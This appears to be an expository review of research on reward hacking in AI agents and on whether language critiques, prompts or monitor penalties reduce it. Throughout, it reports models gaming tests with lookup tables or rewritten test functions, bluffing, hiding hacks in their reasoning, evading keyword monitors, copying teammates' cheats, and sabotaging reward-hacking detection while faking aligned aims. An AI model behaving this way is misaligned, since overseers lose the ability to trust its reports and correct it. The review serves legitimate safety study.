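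Self-distillation can make a critic's mistake permanent. Suppose a critic wrongly advises the agent to subtract holidays that fall on a Saturday, even though the agent's loop already skips Saturdays. If the teacher follows this advice, it will raise the probability of the faulty line, and the student will learn to write that line without being given the advice. SDPO has no reward at this point that could correct the teacher. RLTF-SD, which scores revisions before imitating them, would reject the faulty line if one of the five tests included a Saturday holiday.

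Accurate feedback can fail too. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined six small models that had called a software tool incorrectly and then seen the error message. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they repeated the failed call exactly on 19% of items, though they had never produced it before the failure. Most of the effect came from the failed call being in the prompt, where the models tended to copy it, and the error message made little difference.

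Models can still use criticism well. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding an explicit self-critique step improved revised answers in most settings, and few answers went from right to wrong. *ReCrit* (2026) trains models to treat a critique as a reason to check their work and to change the answer only if the new analysis supports it. In its examples, the critic never gives the answer, and the model has to find the weak step itself. This approach makes a wrong critique less harmful, but the agent depends more on its own ability to check, which is probably weakest on the tasks where it most needs a critic.

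## Is the fault that the reward is sparse, or that it is wrong?

People who want to add critiques and people who want to repair the verifier disagree about what causes gaming. If an agent takes shortcuts because a single pass or fail gives it too little guidance, more frequent guidance should make shortcuts rarer. But if the cause is that the reward reinforces the wrong behavior, giving it more often could make gaming worse.

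### Rewards along the way

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that received rewards throughout the race. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI trained the agent on these points, assuming they would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

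Krakovna and colleagues call the points a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide an agent toward its goal. But the points were the game's own score, not a guide that OpenAI added. You could therefore describe the fault as poor guidance toward the right goal or as the wrong goal. Either way, the rewards were frequent and the agent still didn't finish the race.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rebuilt the boat race as a small text grid. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single reward tile, even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. It collected less reward (9.43) than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps (24.07). The prompt did not explain the goal or the rewards, so GPT-5-mini may have failed to work out the task, although the paper calls its behaviour reward hacking. The paper's training experiments are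 better evidence. Reinforcement learning on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters widened the gap between the reward the models received and a hidden score for the intended behaviour. Sparse rewards make it difficult to assign credit finely, but assigning credit more finely did not close the gap.

Dense rewards can also help a lot. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for much simpler agents in grid worlds. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With a reward only at the goal, it succeeded 2.3% of the time. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a new function for each of ten runs, adding rewards along the way, success averaged 58.3%. The runs ranged from almost complete success to almost complete failure, depending mostly on which function Haiku had written.

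One of these functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps were worth as much as a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles collecting the step rewards and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. On a different task, crossing a gap in lava, Haiku's rewards lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

Wang and colleagues then trained an agent briefly on each function and sent Haiku a diagnosis. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, the diagnosis included a warning that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. After up to three rounds of revision, success on the key-and-door task rose to 97.6%.

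Much of this gain came from the prompt's general list of common mistakes. With the list and the bare results, but no specific warnings, the success rate was 87.6%. In a stricter comparison, the first version of the function was also written using the list and a full description of the task. Diagnosis then brought no statistically reliable improvement for any of three language models on either of two tasks.

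The warning also depends on measuring success separately from the reward. Two simulated running tasks had no such measure, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking every time. Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

### Are sparse rewards harder to exploit?

The example of rewarding an agent for walking forward supports the claim by Yang and colleagues that sparse rewards are harder to hack, since an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal has no reason to walk in circles. But the example compares a sound reward with the same reward plus a bad addition, so it doesn't show that sparse rewards in general are safer than dense ones.

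The robot arm that flipped the Lego block exploited a badly described outcome; its reward included no extra bonuses. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better description would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Adding these conditions makes the reward harder to exploit because the block has to meet all of them at once. Additions make a reward easier to exploit when the agent can collect them separately, as it could with the reward for each step.

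*Wan-R1* (2026) compared rewards for a model that generates videos of an agent solving a maze. When a second model judged whether each video solved the maze, the generator learned to show smooth, confident movement along wrong paths. With a sparse reward for reaching the goal, the agent in its videos got there by roundabout routes, since every success earned the same reward. Training was stable with a dense reward for following the correct path, checked by a rule. In this case the dense reward was safer than a single overall judgement because it depended on the path rather than on how purposeful the movement looked.

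Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on sparse rewards can be right for the wrong reasons. Their claim is reasonable as a warning against adding bonuses to a sound outcome reward, but even then, whether it holds depends on the kind of bonus.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

There is a way to add guidance without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state a number called its potential, Φ, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

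γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. The agent gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and pays when it moves back.

Suppose the agent repairing the working-days function can run the five tests after each edit, and the potential is 0.2 times the number of tests that currently pass. The first edit gets two tests to pass, the second brings the total to four, and the third undoes both edits. The table compares a simple bonus of 0.2 for each newly passing test with the potential-based bonus. The last column discounts each bonus back to the start of this loop.

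| Edit | Tests passing | Simple bonus | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 → 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.360 |
| Second | 2 → 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.288 |
| Third | 4 → 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.648 |
| Total | | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With the simple bonus, the agent can keep earning 0.8 by breaking and repairing the same code, while the potential-based bonus gives it nothing for this loop. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a real case from 1998 in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle rode in circles. Its designers had rewarded it for riding toward the goal without penalising it for riding away.

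The same cancellation happens over a whole attempt. With γ = 1, the sum adds and subtracts each intermediate potential once, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. If the designers set the potential to zero when the attempt ends, every attempt from the same starting point gets the same total bonus, −Φ(start), so the bonus can't change which policy earns the most. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus that depends on moves between states can guarantee this for every task.

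A potential-based bonus also preserves a bad ranking. A lookup table and a real repair each earn 1 for passing the five tests, and the bonus adds the same total to both, so they remain tied. If circling the lagoon earns the most points in CoastRunners, it still earns the most after the designers add such a bonus for progress around the course.

In the simplest form of GRPO, such a bonus would have no effect. All the attempts in a group start from the same state, so the bonus would change each attempt's total reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean would remove the change. The bonus can help only if the algorithm credits individual steps. Haiku's reward functions did not follow the potential-based form, so they could have changed which policy was best.

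### When honest work rarely succeeds

Sparsity matters most when honest attempts almost never pass, because training may then reinforce only shortcuts. Helff and colleagues found 458 shortcuts on the harder half of their train puzzles and 40 on the easier half. The lax check accepted the same kind of list at every level, but the intended rule was harder to find in the harder puzzles.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out how a faulty reward and rare success combine. In one of its tasks, a model sees a Python function and has to say whether it is correct or buggy. Answering "correct" earns b without any check, while answering "buggy" earns r only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. The model can therefore bluff by calling a buggy function "correct", and it will always earn b for doing so.

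Suppose a fraction p of the model's honest attempts find a working input, which earns r. An honest attempt then earns pr on average, while a bluff earns b. In a group that contains both, training favours honesty if pr is greater than b and bluffing if it is less. For example, with b = 1 and r = 1.25, training favours bluffing when p is 0.6 (pr = 0.75) and honesty when p is 0.9 (pr = 1.125), although the reward for bluffing is equally wrong in both cases.

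Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, using models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. No run that started with a ratio above 1 ended in a collapse of honesty, which they define as honest answers on at most 20% of the relevant problems. Some runs that started slightly below 1 also avoided this, because the model got better at honest answers before bluffs replaced them.

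A "lottery" experiment tested this explanation by rewarding honest answers at random, at the starting model's success rate. The average reward was the same at first as in ordinary runs, but the model could not raise it by improving. On one set of logic puzzles, with a ratio of 0.95, honesty dipped in four ordinary runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed.

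They also trained a model on harder logic puzzles, at first rewarding only verified answers, which raised its success rate p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to the faulty reward, which also rewarded bluffs. Three runs from this better model ended 78% to 82% honest, while three runs from the original model with the same faulty reward ended 20% to 47% honest. The model's starting ability made a large difference to how much it bluffed, but the success rate may not explain the whole difference, because the first phase also changed how the model answered the puzzles on which the unchecked answer was right.

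Increasing the reward for honest answers helps only up to a point. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models learned to call correct functions buggy. They recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions, down from 80% and 74% before this training.

The lookup table is a harder case than most of these bluffs. It always passes and earns the same reward as a real repair, so r equals b and the ratio is p, which cannot exceed 1. Help with honest repairs would reduce the lookup table's advantage, but at best the two would tie. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes tasks in which some shortcut earns more than any strategy that follows the rules, even though a recorded run shows that an agent can complete each task within them.

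### More information without more reward

An agent can also receive extra information that doesn't count toward its reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) compared two kinds of feedback in two games about cooperation. A language model wrote a program to control ten players, saw the results and revised the program three times, with no change to the model's weights. One version of the feedback gave only the average reward per player. The other added four measures, with definitions in words: efficiency, equality, how long resources lasted and how peaceful the players were. In both cases, the model was instructed to maximise the reward.

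In Gathering, players collect apples and can temporarily knock out their rivals. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players clean a river, which lowers the cleaners' own reward but benefits everyone. The table shows efficiency, the players' total reward per time step.

| Game | Model | Score only | Score plus measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
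| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 |

Gallego attributes the difference between the games to what he calls feedback aliasing. In Cleanup, having too few cleaners can produce the same low score as having too many, although the two problems need opposite corrections. When there are too few, the apples run out, which shows up in the measure of how long resources last. When there are too many, the measure of inequality reveals it, because the cleaners give up reward while others collect the apples. With these extra measures, the model wrote programs that sent out more cleaners as pollution rose, whereas with the score alone it wrote programs that assigned fixed cleaning roles. In Gathering, the score already showed which way to improve.

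This is good, though limited, evidence that a bare score can leave out useful information even when it measures the right thing. Efficiency is the average reward on a different scale, so the new information must have come from the other three measures or from the definitions. The evidence is limited because there were only three runs for each combination, and in Cleanup the ranges of results with and without the measures overlapped for both models.

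Gallego found no gaming in these runs, so they can't show whether the social measures would have reduced it. In a separate test, he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write programs that cheated. It found five attacks that altered the game itself, for example by moving a player directly onto apples. Some increased the reward up to 59-fold and also improved the social measures, so a critic reading those measures would have seen better cooperation.

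### How far the faults come apart

Researchers can change one fault in an experiment without changing the other. Helff and colleagues changed the verifier, and Bottman and Oblomkov changed the rate of honest success. Both changes affected gaming.

The two faults are harder to separate in an ordinary training run, because the hacked share depends on both. One useful test is to ask whether the shortcut would still earn at least as much as honest work if every honest attempt succeeded. If it would, the reward needs repair. If not, help with the task may be enough, provided it arrives before the model comes to rely on the shortcut. A critique that points out the Saturday mistake in the working-days function gives this kind of help, but it doesn't repair the reward.

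## Does language feedback reduce the gaming it targets?

A critique may make lookup tables rarer indirectly, by helping agents make honest repairs, or it may object to the lookup table itself. Whether agents then stop writing lookup tables is a separate question, as is whether the critique achieves more than lowering the reward for the same attempts would.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a language-model judge reads every attempt that passes the five tests and recognises most of the lookup tables. In one training run, any attempt the judge calls a lookup table gets a reward of 0. In another, the same judge writes a critique of each lookup table it finds, and the agent learns from the critique. A third run uses only the five tests. If gaming falls equally in the two runs with the judge and stays high in the third, the reduction came from the judge's detection of lookup tables, and putting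 the objection into words did not reduce gaming further. The critiques should leave out any worked solution, because a solution would help the agent even if it learned nothing from the criticism.

The developers then need to check the results independently, for example with hidden pairs of dates and a person who reads the code. The agent should work without critiques during this check. Otherwise the results would show what the critic can prevent rather than what the agent has learned.

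Suppose that 100 attempts before training consist of 40 honest passes, 30 shortcuts and 30 failures. The table gives three invented results of training.

| Result | Honest passes | Old shortcuts | New shortcuts | Failures | Pass rate | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 43% |
| Gaming suppressed | 41 | 5 | 0 | 54 | 46% | 11% |
| Gaming replaced by honest work | 60 | 5 | 0 | 35 | 65% | 8% |
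| Gaming moved | 40 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 70% | 43% |

The old shortcut falls from 30 attempts to 5 in all three cases, so a detector built only for lookup tables would show the same improvement each time. The pass rate is even more misleading. It is highest when the agent has switched to another trick, such as overwriting the test function, and lowest when training has removed 25 shortcuts without reducing honest work. Suppression is still a gain, because an open failure usually does less harm than a shortcut that looks like a success. But the agent gets noticeably more work done only when honest passes replace the shortcuts.

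When Moya and colleagues ask for fewer hacks without less correct work, they mean the number of hacks, because the share of passes that are hacks can fall even as hacks increase. For example, if honest passes rose from 40 to 60 and hacks from 30 to 35, that share would fall from 43% to 37%.

With 100 attempts in each sample, a difference between 40 and 41 honest passes could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 7 attempts. Each version of the training also needs several runs, because chance can determine the result of a single run.

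Attempts that tamper with the tests but still solve the problem are hard to classify. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies a setting in which a model can redefine the function that runs its tests. It counts a solution that passes only with the model's version of the function as reward hacking. Sometimes the model redefines the function but also solves the problem correctly, and the paper puts these attempts in a separate category. Hidden tests alone would miss this tampering because the answer is correct, but a critique about tampering with tests should reduce it.

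*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) handles a related problem by measuring gaming and skill separately. The model can edit its evaluator when the researchers measure how often it cheats, but not when they measure how many problems it can solve, so shortcuts can't inflate the measure of skill.

Few experiments appear to meet all these conditions. Most papers on training with critiques did not measure gaming, and Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether SDPO can improve alignment in open-ended writing. The closest evidence comes from experiments that vary the text an agent receives before, during or after its work, and from experiments that penalize an agent based on a monitor's verdict.

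### Instructions before the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. One version changes a single expected value, as if one of the working-days tests required 7 instead of the correct 6. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different answer. An agent that follows the description can't pass, so the benchmark counts every pass as cheating.

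They compared four prompts on the conflicting version of problems from LiveCodeBench. All four told the model not to modify the tests, and they differed in what else they asked for:

- The loosest prompt told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests.
- The second left out the request to pass the tests.
- The third asked the model to point out faulty tests and explained that a correct program mattered more than passing them.
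- The strictest told the model to stop if it found a faulty test, explain the fault, and not tailor its code to the tests.

GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either of the two loosest prompts. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 cheated 33% of the time. The prompt made no statistically significant difference to the models' performance on the original problems.

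The loosest prompt told the models to pass the tests, which no program could do without cheating, so some of the cheating may be a response to contradictory instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models cheated at a similar rate under the second prompt, which didn't tell them to pass the tests. The strictest prompt also gave the models another option when they found a bad test, which may have mattered as much as the prohibition.

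Prompts made less difference in larger projects. On conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues found that a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting the model end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help had a much larger effect on OpenAI's models, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

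Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar split between developers when they gave models a way to abandon an impossible task. Gaming fell sharply in models from OpenAI and xAI, but stayed the same or rose slightly in the others. The option worked best in the data-entry job with the empty file. When the prompt told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, Grok invented an answer 7% of the time, and every other model did so less than 3% of the time.

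These are mostly cases of suppression, in the terms of the invented table. An impossible task can't be passed honestly, so the best alternative to cheating is to fail openly or report the fault.

Adding a sentence to a prompt can also increase cheating. Vaid used problems from *ImpossibleBench* and ended every prompt with a rule against bypassing tests or treating test inputs as special cases. Some prompts also explained that code passing the visible tests would be labeled "accepted", which described the verifier but did not permit cheating. Agents working alone with this explanation cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in teams, with neither the explanation nor any teammates' work to look at, cheated in 4 of 68.

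Instructions can also clear up confusion that looks like gaming. In the text version of the boat race, Çağatan and Zhao originally gave the models no goal. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its score on the hidden measure of intended behaviour rose from −9.06 to 21.96. The reasoning version of the model scored 48.42 without the instruction, so a missing goal explains only part of the failure.

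### Instructions while the shortcut still earns reward

The models in those experiments had fixed weights, but during reinforcement learning, the reward keeps reinforcing the shortcut even when an instruction discourages it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models on programming tasks with prompts that described three ways to cheat. Some prompts asked the model to use these methods, others forbade it, and the rest fell in between. Prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating, but all four models still learned to cheat.

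Prompts that discouraged hacking also led the models to hide or disguise it, often, in their written reasoning. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, could still identify the three methods as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. A critic that relied on this reasoning would not flag the hacks.

A prompt that describes three ways to cheat also shows the model how to cheat, even if it forbids their use. Hu and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the prompt didn't mention cheating, and the models had instead learned about the testing environment from synthetic documents earlier in training. All four models still learned to cheat.

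Çağatan and Zhao tried gentler encouragement in a gridworld called Absent Supervisor, where a short route to the goal crosses a tile that lowers the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score penalizes the crossing whether or not the supervisor is there. In one prompt, they told the agent to consider unexplored areas and to ask whether the obvious move was the best. The agent explored more at first, but once it found the unpunished short route, it settled on that route, as it had with the ordinary prompt.

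Showing the agent its last ten steps instead of its last two didn't help either. A small bonus for less predictable output also didn't help, and a bonus ten times larger made the model incoherent. In the runs with the 14-billion-parameter model, the reward reached about 40 while the hidden score reached about 25. These experiments are weak evidence about critiques, because the agent never received a comment on what was wrong with its route. They suggest that general advice to explore, or a longer record of its own actions, is a poor substitute for such a comment.

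In inoculation prompting, developers instead tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, then remove that instruction afterwards. This is meant to make the model associate the shortcut with the instruction rather than learn it as its normal way of working. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) credits the method to Wichers et al. (2025) and Tan et al. (2025).

Khalifa and colleagues tried adding the instruction to the prompt while training Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on their arithmetic puzzles. Both models exploited the loophole in nearly all attempts during training, but the cheating almost disappeared when the researchers removed the instruction for testing.

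Every training prompt contained the same words, with no criticism of individual attempts, and the verifier still rewarded the shortcut. The method is inexpensive because it needs no judge, but the developers have to know roughly what the shortcut is. It may also leave the model less able to solve the puzzles, because a model that cheats on nearly every training attempt has few honest attempts to learn from. A low cheating rate at test time would not reveal this problem, since it doesn't show whether the model solved the puzzles or failed them.

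### A monitor's verdict as a penalty

To show that words help, an experiment has to beat a simpler method: train a monitor to recognise shortcuts and subtract its score from the reward. This can work well. *hacktrace* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with the reward

R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A hidden check then measured which passes were honest. Without a penalty, honest passes made up 3% to 6% of attempts. With a penalty from either of two monitors, they made up 16% to 17%. So the penalties increased honest work, as in the "replaced" row of the invented table.

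One of these monitors scored code as the model generated it, and the other relied on the model's reports about itself. Their results diverged with longer training. With λ at 1, the first monitor reduced cheating to 0.0% with 21.3% honest passes, while the second left cheating at 50.9% with 12.5% honest passes. But with λ at 0.5, the first monitor did worse than the second. Comparing critiques with a single badly chosen penalty could therefore make critiques look better than they are.

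Another penalty in *hacktrace* shows how gaming can continue while the monitor's score improves. This monitor scored code only by which words it contained. At first it scored a shortcut above an honest solution in 96% of pairs, but by step 240 it did so in only 14%, much worse than guessing. The model was still cheating in 46% of its passing attempts, but its shortcuts now contained few comments, and 339 of 344 scored below 0.5. The monitor that had scored the code during generation, which played no part in this training, flagged 96% of these shortcuts.

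An agent might evade a critic in the same way. If the critic objects to a lookup table because a comment shows that the answers come from the tests, self-distillation will make both the comment and the stored answers less likely. The agent may learn to write the same table without the comment.

A language-model judge does not always prevent cheating either. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, a model trained with a penalty from such a judge still cheated on 31.6% of test problems when it could edit the evaluator.

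When a monitor misses some shortcuts, developers have another reason to give the ones it catches a lower reward than a failed attempt. If the monitor catches 90% of lookup tables and resets their reward to 0, the same as a failed attempt, the other 10% still get a reward of 1. Training therefore still favours lookup tables on a task where no honest attempt passes.

Developers can also exclude the attempts that the monitor flags from the update. This avoids punishing an honest attempt flagged by mistake, but it gives each shortcut that the monitor misses more reinforcement. Suppose a group of 64 attempts contains 20 lookup tables and 44 failures. Without screening, GRPO gives each lookup table an advantage of 1.48, for a total of 29.7. If the monitor removes 18 of them, the remaining two each get an advantage of 4.69, for a total of 9.4. In this example, catching 90% of the shortcuts removes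 only about 68% of their reinforcement.

Penalties, screening and critiques all depend on recognising the shortcut. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors on attempts known to involve cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% in the larger software projects.

In one case the monitor missed, the task was to stop using two outdated option names in Django, a widely used web framework. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote a correct fix. When the altered test failed, the model changed the code to prefer an outdated name, saying this kept it compatible with older versions. The monitor accepted the explanation. In a fair test, a judge that missed such cheats would give them full reward in one run and fail to criticise them in the other.

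### Feedback after an attempt

Most coding agents already get language feedback in the form of reports on which tests failed. Zhong and colleagues measured its effect by letting models resubmit their work up to ten times. Averaged over the models, the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting versions rose from 33% to 38%. A report of a failed test helps an agent find a bug, but it also shows the agent which output to fake if it is cheating.

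A critic with access to the correct answer could do better if the agent used its feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, on nine kinds of question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full worked solution, and it wrote a critique. A filter masked the final answer if the critique revealed it. The tested model then tried again, up to ten times.

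Critiques helped much more than a bare statement that the answer was wrong. With critiques, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME 2024 competition mathematics problems, 26.7 percentage points higher than with the bare statement. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. This comes close to comparing a numerical score with a critique, although the critiques also drew on worked solutions. However, the comparison measured accuracy on tasks that offered no shortcut, so it did not test whether critiques reduce gaming.

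Even so, every model stopped improving before it reached the accuracy it would have had by using all the feedback. Most of the gains came in the first two to four rounds. On AIME, the best models ended 15 to 25 points short. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after feedback that those options were wrong.

The critiques were not always good enough, so Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the errors that remained after ten tries by the two Claude versions. On four sets of questions, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and up to 30.8% to the feedback itself. Human reviewers agreed with these classifications 96% of the time. The 100% figures rest on few cases, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

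Jiang and colleagues found no clear cause for the models' resistance to feedback. The models were no more resistant when they had been confident in their first answer, when the subject was familiar or when the problem needed more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Making the output more random helped little by itself. Combining this with a rule that excluded answers already tried produced larger gains, but still didn't close the gap.

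These are older models, and newer ones may use feedback better. Resistance to feedback could also affect gaming less than it affects accuracy. An agent can obey a critique of a lookup table just by no longer storing answers, but to pass honestly it must also write a working calendar function, which is the kind of step where the models got stuck. If coding agents resist feedback in the same way, critiques should be better at suppressing shortcuts than at replacing them with honest work.

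More feedback doesn't always improve training either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) used SDPO to train a model to write programs for graphics processors, with and without adding reports from running the code to the teacher's prompt. The model averaged 26.3% with the reports and 30.4% without them, and it did worse with them in all three repetitions. The paper suggests that when the reward is already detailed and frequent, a teacher that interprets the same results in words may add nothing. It measured task performance, so it doesn't show whether the reports changed how the model achieved its scores.

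### Seeing a teammate's cheat rejected

An agent may also learn from feedback on someone else's work. In Vaid's experiments, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' code, usually with each entry labeled "accepted" or "rejected". One test was faulty and every correct program failed it, so an honest agent had to submit code that failed or report the fault.

Marking a cheat as rejected did little to stop other agents from copying it. In experiments that changed only the label, nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, and most still copied it when it was marked as rejected. In another experiment, the file first showed the cheat as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

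Vaid then had a language model review the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (about 34%) that saw the reviewed cheat went on to cheat themselves.

Written warnings worked better under some conditions. In one experiment where the file had no labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 18 of 84 when an honest teammate posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating. In another experiment, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

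Officially accepting a teammate's cheat largely cancelled the warning's effect. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted". Where the message appeared also mattered. When an honest agent's note about abandoning the task appeared above its code in the shared file, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note.

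Of these experiments, this probably comes closest to comparing a bare verdict with a critique of gaming, and the critique looks more effective. But the rejections and the warnings came from different experiments, and a warning also identified the faulty test and the rule that applied, which a label did not. A note that the test was faulty reduced copying even without a prohibition, from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models' weights never changed, so these results show how agents respond to such text in context, but not what they would learn from training on it.

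Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The first is that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The second is that the cheat gives them code that passes a test every honest program fails, and they can still see that code when the cheat is labeled as rejected. The second explanation fits the agents that copied rejected cheats. It also suggests leaving the full shortcut out of critiques used in training, since quoting it would give the agent a working copy. Neither explanation accounts for Claude Opus 5.5, which saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one.

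## Does a correction last once the feedback stops?

A warning in a prompt affects only the agents that read it. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability" to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. When the prompt linked to a definition of ability as the model's own thinking, the model used the engine in none of five games. Hoang points out that a model could reasonably count its tools as part of its ability, so some of this may be misunderstanding rather than gaming. Training on critiques is supposed to have a more durable effect than a prompt warning, but agents that improve in the same way during training can have learned different lessons. Suppose developers train the working-days agent on critiques until it stops writing lookup tables. It may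 have learned to do the task as intended, to avoid lookup tables, or to please whoever is grading. The table shows how an agent that learned each lesson would be expected to behave on a new task with no critic.

| What the agent learned | A lookup table would pass | Only a different shortcut would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task as intended | Honest attempt | Honest attempt |
| Avoid lookup tables | Honest attempt | May take the shortcut |
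| Please the grader | Depends on whether it expects the grader to object | Depends on whether it expects the grader to object |

A real agent could learn some mixture of these. Testing it only on lookup tables, with a reviewer obviously present, would not tell them apart.

### Safety training that worked in conversation

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues of how gaming generalises. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then chose programming environments from Anthropic's production training that a model could exploit, and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning.

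The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

They then applied ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects which responses people prefer. The training prompts resembled normal conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved when tested as an agent. A developer who tested only chat behaviour would have concluded that the correction had worked.

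Safety training on a wider range of situations, preventing the cheating, and inoculation prompting were all effective. Inoculation prompting broke most of the link between cheating and other misconduct, even though the model still cheated in training. The study doesn't show how often such misconduct arises in normal training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of cheating and chose environments it could exploit. But it is good evidence that a correction can fail to carry over from one kind of work to another. The model may have failed on agent tasks because it had learned good behaviour only for conversations, or because it had learned what graders reward in conversations, and the results fit both explanations.

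Anthropic's model trained on 80 hackable environments, described in August 2026, went further in the same direction. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's reward-seeker research as a sign that reward hacking could generalise to autonomous cyberattacks. It also cites that research for the point that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade the monitor through their actions. If a model is trying to evade the monitor, a better-worded objection from that monitor may not change the model's aim.

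### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether a model follows its grader or its users, researchers need a case where the grader rewards something other than what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such cases by changing what models believed. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

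The method has three steps:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, set in a fictional world. In one world, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. In another, the preferences are reversed.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set of documents.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, which don't mention these preferences. The researchers compare how often each copy uses the style.

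Suppose the style is a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python, and the alternative is an explicit loop. If 70% of programs contain comprehensions when the grader prefers them and 30% do when it prefers loops, the gap is 40 percentage points in the direction of the grader's preference. A general tendency to use comprehensions would raise both figures and leave the gap roughly the same. In their main comparisons, Højmark and colleagues use log-odds instead of percentages because a rate already near 0 or 100% can hardly move.

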